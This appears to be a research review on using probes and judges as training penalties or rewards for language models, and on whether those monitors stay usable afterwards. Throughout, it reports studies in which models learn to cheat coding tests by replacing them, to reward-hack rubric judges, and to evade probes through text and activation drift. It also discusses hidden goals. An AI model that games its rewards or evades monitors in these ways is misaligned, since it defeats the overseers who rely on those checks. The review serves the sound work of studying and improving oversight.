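Most of the experiments used the coding task, where training lasted 400 steps. One monitor was a probe on the trained model's own activations, fitted to examples of deception from other tasks. Another was a judge, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters that read the answers. Each time a monitor flagged an answer, the researchers subtracted a penalty as large as the reward for passing the tests.

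Most runs still ended with the model cheating. With the judge, the model's honest performance ended slightly higher than it started, but far below that of a model trained without the loophole. With the probe, it ended slightly lower than it started.

### Why random errors did less harm

The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The model can't learn to exploit these monitors' mistakes because they follow no pattern. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

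Wong and colleagues relate the results for simulated monitors to the average reward for cheating. Passing the tests earns 3, code that runs earns 0.5 and the penalty is 3. If the monitor catches 90% of cheats, a successful cheat earns on average

3 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

At the point where cheating began to spread, honest attempts solved about 35% of the problems. With false alarms on 10% of honest attempts, they earned on average

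0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty therefore earned more reward. The paper describes the false alarms as falling on 10% of *correct* attempts, but the figure of 1.25 requires penalties on 10% of all honest attempts, including the failures. Penalising only the correct ones would give about 1.45, and honesty would still earn more.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the real monitors, using their error rates on a set of labelled answers from before the monitored runs:

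| Monitor | Accuracy | Cheats caught | Honest attempts flagged | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Real judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Real probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The real monitors looked accurate mainly because they rarely flagged honest work. They missed so many cheats that cheating already earned at least as much reward as honest work, so evasion doesn't explain all of their failure. Comparing them with the 90% simulated monitor on accuracy alone would be misleading.

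The 70% simulated monitor is a better comparison. On these figures, it gives the model a stronger incentive to cheat than either real monitor, yet it did at least as well as they did. Its catch rate stays at 70% whatever the model writes, while a real monitor's catch rate can fall as the model changes. If it falls to zero, a cheat earns the full 3.5. In the first three runs against the Qwen judge, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%.

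Accuracy before training also poorly predicted which judges would stay accurate. Four judges performed similarly on the labelled answers, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. The model's honest success rate ended at 19.4% with the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% with the Qwen judge. Letting the judges reason before answering helped one and harmed another. Three judges not used in the Qwen-judge runs lost 30 to 34% of their accuracy on the same answers, so checking with a different judge would not have been reliable.

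### How strong the signal should be

A weak or rare penalty can leave the model's behaviour unchanged, while a very strong one can mainly teach the model to avoid the monitor. To study this trade-off, Wong and colleagues divided the average size of the monitor's penalty by the average of the other rewards over the first 20 steps. If the penalty averages 0.3 and the other rewards average 1.5, the ratio is 0.2.

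Higher ratios went with fewer cheating runs (a correlation of −0.65) and with more evasion in the activations (a correlation of −0.24 with drift, where negative drift means evasion). The second relationship is much weaker, so a stronger signal reduced cheating more consistently than it increased evasion. In the most extreme setting, where the penalty was doubled and made proportional to the probe's score, the model stopped producing correct answers altogether in 40% of runs, which kept its probe score low. These runs would look like successes if only successful cheats were counted.

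The gentlest option was screening, which drops flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. With a probe, screening prevented drift completely, but some models still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the beginning. Training neither reinforces nor discourages a dropped cheat. Even when the researchers used the true labels to screen out every successful cheat, the model learned to cheat in four runs out of ten. Answers that replaced the tests didn't count as successful cheats if they also solved the problem or if they still failed. These answers stayed in the training data, so the habit of replacing tests could spread.

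Easier problems also reduced cheating. Without any monitor, all the runs on the hardest problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easiest set, where cheating, when it appeared, began about 70 steps later on average. The rewards may partly explain this. Against the 90% simulated monitor, honest attempts earn more than cheating only if they solve more than 20% of the problems, and the model initially solved about 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy one.

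### Whether a penalty alone changes the activations

In the runs with a probe penalty, Wong and colleagues found evasion in both the text and the activations. The model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe already scored wrongly. After cheating became common, the activations began to drift, even though no gradient had passed through the probe. The same text then scored lower in the trained model than in the original, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37).

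This contradicts Taufeeque and colleagues' finding. The drift seems to have come from the penalty rather than from ordinary change during training, because it was concentrated at the layer the probe read and a nearby earlier one, and screening with a probe produced no drift.

Training length is one possible explanation. In Wong and colleagues' runs, drift appeared only after cheating was established, so a shorter experiment could have ended before drift began. A critic quoted earlier suggested that Taufeeque and colleagues' training was too short to show the eventual outcome.

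The KL penalty may matter too. Wong and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001, while Taufeeque and colleagues found honesty when the penalty was strong. The weights aren't directly comparable across tasks and rewards, but a weak penalty would leave the model freer to drift from its starting point in any way.

The cheating also arose differently. Wong and colleagues list *The Obfuscation Atlas* among studies that encouraged cheating with prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties. A model that already cheats when the probe penalty begins may have a settled representation of cheating that is harder to change, while a model that learns to cheat under the penalty may form a representation that the probe misses. Neither team has tested this.

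Differences in the probes' training data are a less likely explanation, since Wong and colleagues trained their coding probe on part of Taufeeque and colleagues' data. The source of the activations could matter more. Wong and colleagues read them from the model as it was being trained, and they note that many earlier studies read them from a frozen copy, where drift can't lower the penalty. They don't say whether Taufeeque and colleagues used a frozen copy in their penalty runs.

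One plausible explanation for how a detached score could change activations is that the same internal features affect both the text and the probe. For example, if answers with a low deception score tend to come from activations in which a "this is ordinary code" feature is strong, making those answers more likely could strengthen the feature in general, including when the model cheats. The update would target only the probabilities of texts, but the activations would change as a side effect. Drift would then be possible but not inevitable, which fits both sets of results.

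Drift can accompany good behaviour as well as bad, so researchers can't infer behaviour from drift, or drift from behaviour. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to cheat, but the probe initially flagged about 60% of its answers, all wrongly. As the activations drifted, these false alarms almost disappeared, making the probe more accurate on that model's answers. Probes fitted to cheats from three earlier runs of the coding task also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but with an average drift of −0.32.

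An experiment could settle much of the disagreement by varying the KL weight and training length in the same task and measuring drift with and without the penalty. Until someone runs it, developers can't assume that detaching the score protects the activations.

### Applying the conditions to other tasks

Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned to the other two tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some of the hard problems with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and used the probes for screening instead of penalties.

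The original probe penalty had not reduced sycophancy in medical chat. The revised version lowered it by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, but also lowered performance by 1.2 points. The revised judge lowered sycophancy by 23.2 points without lowering performance. Both reduced sycophancy to about the level of a model trained without the loophole.

The biography task was harder for the probe. A revised judge reduced the rate of hallucinated biographies by 86.2 percentage points, but a revised probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of such biographies in its own data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Screening and easier prompts made the probe's results slightly worse on this task, so neither is a general remedy.

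Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods such as DPO that explore less, a strong KL penalty to keep the model close to an honest one, and a separate monitor that is not used in training. Both studies favour catching more of the bad behaviour even if that means more false alarms, but the harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged answer. Reviewing it wastes money, while penalising it automatically can teach the model to avoid honest answers that happen to trigger the detector.

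Some of these conditions conflict with what developers want from training. Reinforcement learning generally outperforms methods like DPO because it explores, and recent training of reasoning models uses increasingly weak KL penalties. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the KL strength they used would be practical for the largest models. A probe may detect lies more easily in larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies it misses. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, no intervention eliminated reward hacking without reducing performance, and they advise developers to fix loopholes in tasks as well as monitor for their use.

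## Whether the model can still be monitored afterwards

Developers who train a model against a probe may still be able to detect the concept afterwards, depending on which detector they use. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, for example, some models evaded the probe used in training, but a newly fitted probe could still detect harm from their activations.

Fel and colleagues argue that a claim about monitorability is only as precise as the detector it refers to. They define five levels, each of which lets researchers change more of the original monitor:

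| Level | Detector used after training | What researchers may change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | Nothing |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The direction |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | The direction and the type of probe |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | The direction, the type of probe and the layer |
| 5 | Another model | Everything |

If the original probe fails, the other levels help researchers work out why. If a new linear probe succeeds, the concept still lies along some direction at that layer, but if only a nonlinear probe succeeds, no single direction captures it any more. Researchers learn less about the trained model from success at level 5, because another model may recognise harm in a text even if nobody can read harm from the activations of the model that wrote it.

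Most of the evidence below comes from Goodfire, which would benefit commercially if models could still be monitored. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire announced intentional design alongside a $150 million funding round that valued it at $1.25 billion. Its web page *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI* invites anyone training or fine-tuning a model to get in touch. Fel and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can check the results.

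### Countdown and chess

In the Countdown experiment described earlier, the prompt gives a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters only a range that contains the target number. The model can cheat by opening a forbidden file that holds the number.

The model can also earn the full reward honestly, because the target is always the lowest number in the range. It can learn this by trial and error, then solve problems on the first attempt without opening the file. The test therefore favours internal penalties, since cheating earns no more reward than an honest method that the model can easily learn.

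Fel and colleagues trained for 150 updates and repeated most conditions with three random seeds. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of rollouts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty based on a random direction had the same result. Penalties based on the concept nearly eliminated the cheating within about ten updates.

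The researchers then gave the trained models chess puzzles, with a forbidden file that contained the best move. None of the models had trained on chess.

| Training on Countdown | Opens the file, Countdown | Solves honestly, Countdown | Opens the file, chess | Solves honestly, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.15 | – | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
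| Penalty from the model's own activations | Near 0 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.004 or less | 0.48–0.60 |
| Penalty from a frozen reader | Near 0 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.004 or less | 0.71 |

The chess results show that the models had learned more than a rule about one file name, although both tasks tempt the model with a forbidden file that contains the answer. If the original model had stopped cheating and solved every puzzle on which it used to cheat, its honest score would have been 0.26 + 0.30 = 0.56. The model trained with the frozen reader had a higher honest score, so it must also have solved puzzles that the original model failed.

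Discarding the rollouts that opened the file worked in only one of the three seeds. Wong and colleagues had a similar problem when they screened out successful cheats, because training doesn't discourage behaviour that is left out of the training data.

Fel and colleagues tested the monitors by running the original model's rollouts through each trained model and applying probes to the activations. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on forbidden actions and the accuracy on permitted ones, so guessing scores 0.5. The original probe fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when training had sent a gradient through the score, but stayed at 0.87 to 0.90 with the other penalties. A new linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 on every trained model.

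The original probe therefore became almost useless in one condition and somewhat worse in the others, but the information was still there. Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. If training lowered all the scores by the same amount, the probe would miss more cheats at the old threshold but still score them above honest actions, so lowering the threshold would restore its accuracy. The published figures don't show how much of the fall came from such a shift.

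Fel and colleagues had to use the original model's rollouts because the penalised models rarely cheated. The test shows these models still represent familiar cheating in a form a probe can detect. If one of them later found a new way to cheat, the new probe might miss it.

### Why the gradient matters

Fel and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained for harmlessness, using the Mistral and Llama models that Libon and colleagues had used. Here they measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They also ran a test on sycophancy, penalising a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model during preference training for relying on a sycophancy direction.

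| Experiment | Original probe before training | Original probe after training | New linear probe | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, gradient through the score | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 | 3 |
| Countdown, no gradient through the score | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 | 3 |
| Harmlessness, gradient through the score | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 1 |
| Harmlessness, same probe used as a reward | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | – | 1 |
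| Sycophancy, penalty on reliance | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1 |

The Countdown rows give balanced accuracy and the others give AUROC, so the sizes of the falls aren't directly comparable.

A further experiment suggests that the gradient was the cause. The researchers first trained the models with a loss computed on a frozen copy of the original model. They then added a loss that sent a gradient through the original probe's score on the trained model's activations. Adding this loss lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

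The loss acted at layer 19, where the training probe read the model, but the original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onwards because the gradient also passed through the earlier layers. Keeping an old probe at another affected layer would have given a developer little protection. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC at layer 19 was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New linear probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.87 across the layers.

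Without a gradient through the score, the original probe stayed accurate even when the concept's direction changed a lot. With a reward from a frozen reader, the difference of means for harm turned by about 50° on Mistral, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. A probe can stay accurate after such a turn because its weights differ from the direction in which activations change. In the earlier example with four texts, harm shifted activations by (3, 1) and the probe had weights (1, −1), so harm raised the probe's score by 3 − 1 = 2. Suppose training changed the shift to (1, −1). The difference of means would turn by about 63°, but harm would still raise the score by 1 + 1 = 2. We therefore have to test the probe itself to find out whether it still works, because measuring how far the direction has moved doesn't show this.

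These results support detaching the score, but they don't guarantee that the original probe will keep working. Wong and colleagues found that a detached penalty lowered the probe's readings on cheats the trained model had written. Fel and colleagues mostly tested texts from other sources, which could hide this kind of change. They also expect longer training to degrade the original probe, even with a frozen reader.

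The sycophancy test was also fairly easy. The examples were scripted replies, such as an apology for a mistake or a refusal to change the answer, and the probe read the words that came before the answer, so a new probe could succeed by recognising an apology. Fel and colleagues reduced sycophantic behaviour in models with up to 32 billion parameters, but their detailed monitoring results come from a single run on the 7-billion-parameter model.

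### What can happen to a penalised concept

The bird classifier makes it easier to see why a probe fails, because the researchers know the background of every picture. The penalties made the classifier much more accurate on the hardest combination of bird and background, but its representation of the background could keep its original direction, move to another, disappear, or remain in a form that only a nonlinear probe could detect.

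When the researchers penalised a fixed direction, the classifier stopped using the background along that direction, but its earlier layers began to represent the background along another one. The original probe no longer worked well, though a new linear probe could find the background again. Re-estimating the direction helped only if the researchers did it often enough. When they re-estimated it every 50 training steps, accuracy on the hardest combination rose from about 85% to 95%. When they re-estimated it only every 5,000 steps, the classifier came to rely on the background again between updates.

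When training could satisfy a penalty by shrinking the background's component of the activation, information about the background disappeared from the last layer. For each kind of bird, the average activations for pictures with land and water backgrounds merged, and even a new nonlinear probe could not detect the background. Another model could still detect it from the picture, but a monitor at that layer could not.

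At the last layer, the most accurate penalties brought the original probe close to guessing. A developer who chose a penalty by accuracy alone would have been left with a probe that no longer worked as a monitor. The plain gradient penalty and two versions that add noise kept the original probe's AUROC near 1.0. When the researchers applied the penalties at an intermediate layer, every penalty kept the AUROC between 0.98 and 1.0, and accuracy on the hardest combination was between 85.9% and 93.8%.

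The nonlinear form appeared when the researchers tried to erase the background at that intermediate layer instead of penalising reliance on it. One of their erasure methods, LEACE, makes the average activation the same for both backgrounds. After LEACE, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe had more than 0.98.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose activations have two dimensions:

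| Background | Activation | First number × second number |
|---|---|---|
| Water | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Water | (−2, −2) | 4 |
| Land | (2, −2) | −4 |
| Land | (−2, 2) | −4 |

Both backgrounds have an average activation of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates them. But the product of the two numbers is positive for water and negative for land. A later layer can recover the same information by computing

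|first + second| − |first − second|

which is 4 for water and −4 for land. This is now a single number that a linear probe can read. In the real classifier, linear probes worked again within two layers of the erasure. A developer who checked only the erased layer with linear probes would have concluded, wrongly, that the background was gone.

A new linear probe detects a concept that has moved, and a nonlinear probe or a probe at a later layer detects one that has become nonlinear. Fel and colleagues don't claim that these are the only possible changes. A model might also represent a concept through more complicated combinations of features, or spread it across several layers or tokens.

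### Updating the probe too often

If a concept can move, it seems natural to update the probe during training. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda feared that doing so would eventually produce models that no probe could read easily. Fel and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in a very small artificial network.

The network predicted a yes-or-no label from several numbers, one of which the researchers didn't want it to use. They removed that number's direction from the activations and continued training, regularly finding and removing its new direction. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with all the numbers and 65.2% without the unwanted one.

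When the researchers updated the direction at intervals of 20 steps or more, the network rebuilt a linear representation of the unwanted number between updates. A linear probe could predict 90 to 93% of the number's variation. Removing the new direction reduced accuracy to about 50%, because that direction also carried permitted information.

When they updated it at least every 10 steps, a linear probe could predict less than 2% of the variation in the number. But accuracy stayed at about 80% even after a new removal, so the network was still using the number. It had learned to represent the number as a product with other numbers, as in the example above, and a nonlinear probe could predict 99% of the variation. In a similar network trained with five seeds, updating every 20 steps was enough to cause this, so the interval at which it begins depends on the network and the task.

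The researchers didn't see this in their language models. In the harmlessness runs, nonlinear probes improved AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04 over linear ones, about as much as in a model trained without a penalty on harm. This may be because nothing rewarded the model for being harmful, whereas the small network always predicted better if it kept using the unwanted number.

The sycophancy run is a closer comparison, because the preference data did encourage sycophancy and the researchers updated the direction every 10 steps. A linear probe could still detect sycophancy after 975 steps. However, the penalty was for relying on the direction, so the model could avoid it while still representing sycophancy clearly. Nanda's concern is most relevant to long runs in which misbehaviour earns a reward and developers frequently update a probe to suppress it. The results from the small network are a reason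 to check such runs with nonlinear probes as well as linear ones.

### Preference training and supervised fine-tuning

Wehner and Fritz, at the German information security research centre CISPA, trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to be less toxic in two ways: preference training on answers labelled by probes, and supervised fine-tuning with a gradient through the probe's output. They then compared how well the model could be monitored after each.

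They measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, of other original probes that they had kept out of training, and of new probes fitted to the trained model:

| Training | Probes used in training | Original probes kept out | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences labelled by a text classifier | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Preferences labelled by one probe | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Preferences labelled by ten probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
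| Supervised, no probe penalty | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Supervised, penalty from one probe | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Supervised, penalty from ten probes | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Surprisingly, toxicity was easier to read after preference training with probe labels than with classifier labels. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model has to keep the features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, and that probe labels depend on those features. But in both cases the model was trained only on pairs of texts, without the activations behind the labels, so the explanation would have to lie in which pairs the probes selected.

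Chance is another possible explanation, since the researchers used a single seed and describe their results as noisy. After the model was trained with classifier labels, new probes fitted to it did worse than the old ones. With enough data, a new linear probe should usually do at least as well as an old one, so the figure of 0.77 may be partly due to a lack of good examples.

Supervised fine-tuning caused little evasion. The single probe used in training scored 0.94, compared with 0.97 after fine-tuning without a penalty, and new probes scored 0.97. Wehner and Fritz think training mainly lowered the probe's outputs while leaving their order almost unchanged, in which case adjusting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy. The penalty had barely changed the model's behaviour, so this is a weak test of what happens under strong pressure.

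The study gives some support to preference training, where no gradient passes through the probe. But Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they cannot tell whether preference training removed toxic reasoning or only made the model's answers milder. Readable toxic features are useful for monitoring, but they could also be a sign that training changed only the output, which would be a problem for a developer who wanted the model to stop representing toxic replies at all.

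### When nobody has labels for the behaviour

Critics of internal rewards compare interpretability to a held-out test, which loses its value once developers train on it. The success of new probes suggests that developers can replace the test, but only if they have labelled examples for training a new probe. In these experiments, the researchers knew which rollouts had opened the file, which pictures showed water and which replies gave in to the user.

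If developers know which behaviour they want to monitor, they can store labelled examples of it before training. After training, they can run those examples through the model and fit a new probe to its activations, as Fel and colleagues did with Countdown. This doesn't require the trained model to misbehave, but it does require the model to represent its own misbehaviour in much the same way as the stored examples.

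*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a paper on written reasoning, describes monitoring as a transfer task, in which a representation learned for one purpose has to be useful for another. It proposes training models directly on monitoring tasks with correct labels. It also notes that written reasoning is appealing partly because it can reveal "unknown unknowns", problems nobody had thought to look for. No one can label these in advance. A new probe has the same limit. If developers fit it to lies about company accounts, a high AUROC on similar lies doesn't show that it would detect a model concealing its own goals.

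The earlier example of hidden goals shows how much this could matter. In that example, a tool that had not been used in training flagged 90% of models with a hidden goal and 5% of those without one. The chance that a model had a hidden goal fell from 20% before testing to about 2.6% if it passed. Suppose training against the tool halves the share of models with a hidden goal, to 10%, but damages the tool. Developers then repair it with new labels, so that it again flags 90% of models with the kinds of hidden goal they have examples of, but only 10% of models with other kinds.

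If developers have examples of half the kinds of goal that occur, the repaired tool flags 50% of models with a hidden goal. The chance that a model has a hidden goal and passes is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the chance that it has none and passes is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so about 5.5% of models that pass have a hidden goal. That is twice the share for the unused tool, even though training made hidden goals half as common. To match the unused tool, they would need examples covering about 84% of the hidden goals.

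The original probe matters even when a new one works better, because an auditor can apply it immediately, without new labels, to behaviour that nobody has classified. A probe for deception may also respond to a kind of deception that was not in its training examples, as long as later training hasn't altered the features it relies on. Refitting the probe on familiar cases may restore its accuracy on those cases but not its ability to detect unfamiliar ones.

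Auditors can use some methods to look for changes without labels. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that differences in their activations on the first few tokens of random text revealed what the fine-tuning was about. They also used these differences to steer the model. An auditor could use the same approach without knowing what behaviour to look for, provided the developer still had the earlier version of the model.

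Identifying what a model was trained on is easier than finding misbehaviour that the training failed to remove. Comparing a model before and after a run that penalised deception might show only that the run concerned deception, and not whether the model still deceives. Minder and colleagues studied narrow fine-tuning, which leaves strong traces. The traces may be weaker after broader training.

A better test of the objection would keep the labels from the auditors. One team would train several models against a probe, leaving some with a hidden behaviour. A second team, the auditors, would try to identify those models without knowing what the behaviour was or having any examples of it. Their success rate could then be compared with their rate on models that had the same behaviour but had never been trained against a probe.

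## How internal rewards compare with explicit reward specification

Developers who keep probes out of training still need another source of reward. They can write a program that checks answers, give a model a rubric for scoring them, train a reward model on people's preferences, or write principles for a model to apply, as in Constitutional AI. Like probes, each of these is an imperfect measure that the model being trained can learn to exploit.

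| Source of the reward | Cost | Goals it can cover | How a model can game it | What people can read and contest | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Very low per answer | Only what code can check | Exploits a gap in the check | The code | Answers pass without solving the problem |
| Rubric with a model as judge | A judge's time for every answer | Whatever people can list in words | Meets the letter of a criterion, or exploits the judge's errors | The criteria | Long answers that tick every box |
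| Learned reward model | Many comparisons, then one pass per answer | Whatever people can compare | Exploits errors in the predicted preferences | The comparisons | The score rises while quality falls |
| Written principles | A judge's comparisons, then one pass per answer | Broad goals that a judge can interpret | Exploits the judge's reading of the principles | The principles | The model follows a meaning the writers didn't intend |
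| Internal reward | Labelled examples, then little per answer | Concepts the model represents | Writes text that the probe misreads, or changes its activations | The examples and the concept's name | The reading falls while the behaviour continues, and the probe may stop working as a monitor |

Internal rewards can be cheap once someone has paid for the labels. The hallucination probes, for example, cost about 90 times less per correction than a grader with web search.

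### Rubrics and their judges

Rubrics are the closest alternative to internal rewards, because developers use both where no program can check the answer. A rubric lists criteria for a particular prompt and gives each one a weight. A judge, usually a language model, decides which criteria the answer meets:

reward = (weights of desired properties present + weights of undesired properties absent) / total weight

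Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming a drug's main risk, 3 for advising a check-up and 2 for not recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that names the risk and doesn't recommend a dangerous dose, but omits the check-up, scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using rubrics of this kind. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, which had no influence on training, graded the same answers. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

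Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit, and measured how many of them the whole panel rejected:

| Training judge | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medicine | Same, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

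According to the panel, most of the new credit the weaker judge gave late in training was undeserved. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with this judge peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its improvement by update 450.

The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or only shared the criterion's general topic.

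The rubrics also left things out, which a better judge didn't fix. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model when they judged overall quality without them. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. None of the criteria in these data sets had a negative weight, so a false or irrelevant addition lowered the score only if it made the answer fail a criterion.

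Mahmoud and colleagues also found a cheap warning sign in the model's own output probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable it found those answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

If the averages are −1.2 and −0.9 per token, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the model already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric. The gap closely followed the panel's scores in all four main runs. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training while the reward continued to rise. Developers could use such a signal to decide when to stop training, without adding it to the reward.

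Other methods make the rubric itself harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step and reports the best results when it removes 30 to 50% of the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

These remedies can't remove every error in the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

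score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores tends to average out over many answers, but bias doesn't. Suppose a short answer has a true quality of 0.6, and a longer one has a true quality of 0.5 but gains 0.2 from the judge's bias toward length. The longer answer scores 0.7, so training makes such answers more common. A probe's scores can be biased in the same way, and might favour stock phrases or refusals.

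### Rules that people can read

A doctor can read a medical rubric, object to one criterion and suggest a better one. A concept direction is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a doctor reading it could object to little except its name. People can still challenge a probe by examining its training examples and its mistakes. Papadatos and Freedman corrected their sycophancy probe this way, after realising that they had labelled all agreement as sycophantic in their first examples.

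But a judge may not apply a readable rule as written. One judge that Mahmoud and colleagues considered, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, credited 37% of the medical criteria against the panel's verdict. Reading the rubric alone would have given a poor idea of what training with that judge would reward. Broad written principles have the same weakness.

### Reward models as probes

The distinction between internal and explicit rewards is less clear than the table suggests. An ordinary language model ends with a large matrix that converts its last activation into a score for every possible next token. A reward model usually replaces this matrix with a single row of weights, as *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, explains. Its output is therefore

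reward = w · h + b

which is the formula for a linear probe. The difference is that training a reward model usually changes the earlier layers as well as *w* and *b*, so the activations themselves adapt to the preference data.

Prasad and colleagues classify their method as inverse reinforcement learning, the same family as preference-trained reward models, because it infers a reward from labelled examples. They consider the probe's simplicity an advantage. A large reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which will fail on new text. A small probe can learn fewer rules, and it starts from concepts that the probed model has already learned. But a simple probe can still learn the wrong rule. The Stanford students' linear probe for correct solutions learned to reward stock phrases.

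*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) shows how small the difference between a reward model and a probe can be. It averages an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's activations over its reasoning on mathematics problems, then uses a linear classifier to predict from these averages whether the reasoning is correct. The classifier is about 80% accurate at each layer. The paper uses this result to motivate a linear reward model on the same kind of activations, and this reward model is also a probe.

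Most internal rewards also begin with explicit labels. A search-equipped grader labelled the claims for the hallucination probes, and a program labelled the solutions for the Stanford probe. If the labels contain systematic errors, the probe will probably learn them. An internal reward can extend explicit judgements to more text at lower cost, but it still depends on those judgements.

### Reward models built from named features

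A sparse autoencoder can make a reward model easier to inspect. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained one on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. They used only the last token of each sentence, because they wanted features that described whole passages. They then discarded the later layers, froze the autoencoder's encoder, and trained the earlier layers and a set of feature weights on about 80,000 preference pairs:

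reward = sum over features of (feature strength × feature weight)

GPT-4o then named the features by reading texts that activated them. A feature described as "harmful actions and advice" had a negative weight, and one described as "ethical considerations" had a positive weight. Developers can change one weight without retraining the model. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety feature by a constant, good answers to safety prompts received higher rewards, while rewards for other answers barely changed.

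This hybrid needs only ordinary preference data, but gives people more to contest than a single score. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models rank answers, the version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6, while a conventional model with 7.5 billion scored 71.8. Replacing the autoencoder's encoder with random weights before training reduced the score to 68.4, so the learned features contributed to the result.

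The feature names still need checking, since one text that activated "ethical considerations" merely invited the user to ask more questions. Another feature with a positive weight was "calculations and programming", so an answer might score higher just for looking technical. An ordinary reward model could have the same preference, but it would be much harder to notice. The experiments measured how well the model ranked existing answers, and no policy was trained on its scores, so it isn't known whether named features are harder to exploit.

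### A direct comparison on harmfulness

Fel and colleagues compared internal rewards with a text judge on the Mistral and Llama models described earlier. Their internal reward was based on a difference of means between harmful and safe answers, read from a frozen copy of the original model. The judge was a small language model from StrongREJECT, which also supplied the harmfulness measure for the final test.

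Two methods used the judge. For DPO, the judge chose the most and least harmful of four answers to each prompt. For RAFT, the model repeatedly wrote four answers and learned to imitate the one the judge chose as least harmful. The researchers also tested Libon and colleagues' method, which sends a gradient through a probe's score.

On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the internal reward cut the harmfulness score from 0.70 to 0.01 on Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.01 on Llama. DPO and RAFT lowered it only to 0.25 and 0.27 on Mistral. The next table gives results on prompts not used to choose the models, with Mistral first and Llama second in each cell. In the "forced opening" test, the researchers wrote a compliant start to the answer and the model continued it.

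| Training | Harmfulness | Harmfulness, forced opening | Safe prompts answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| DPO with the judge's labels | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.42 | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
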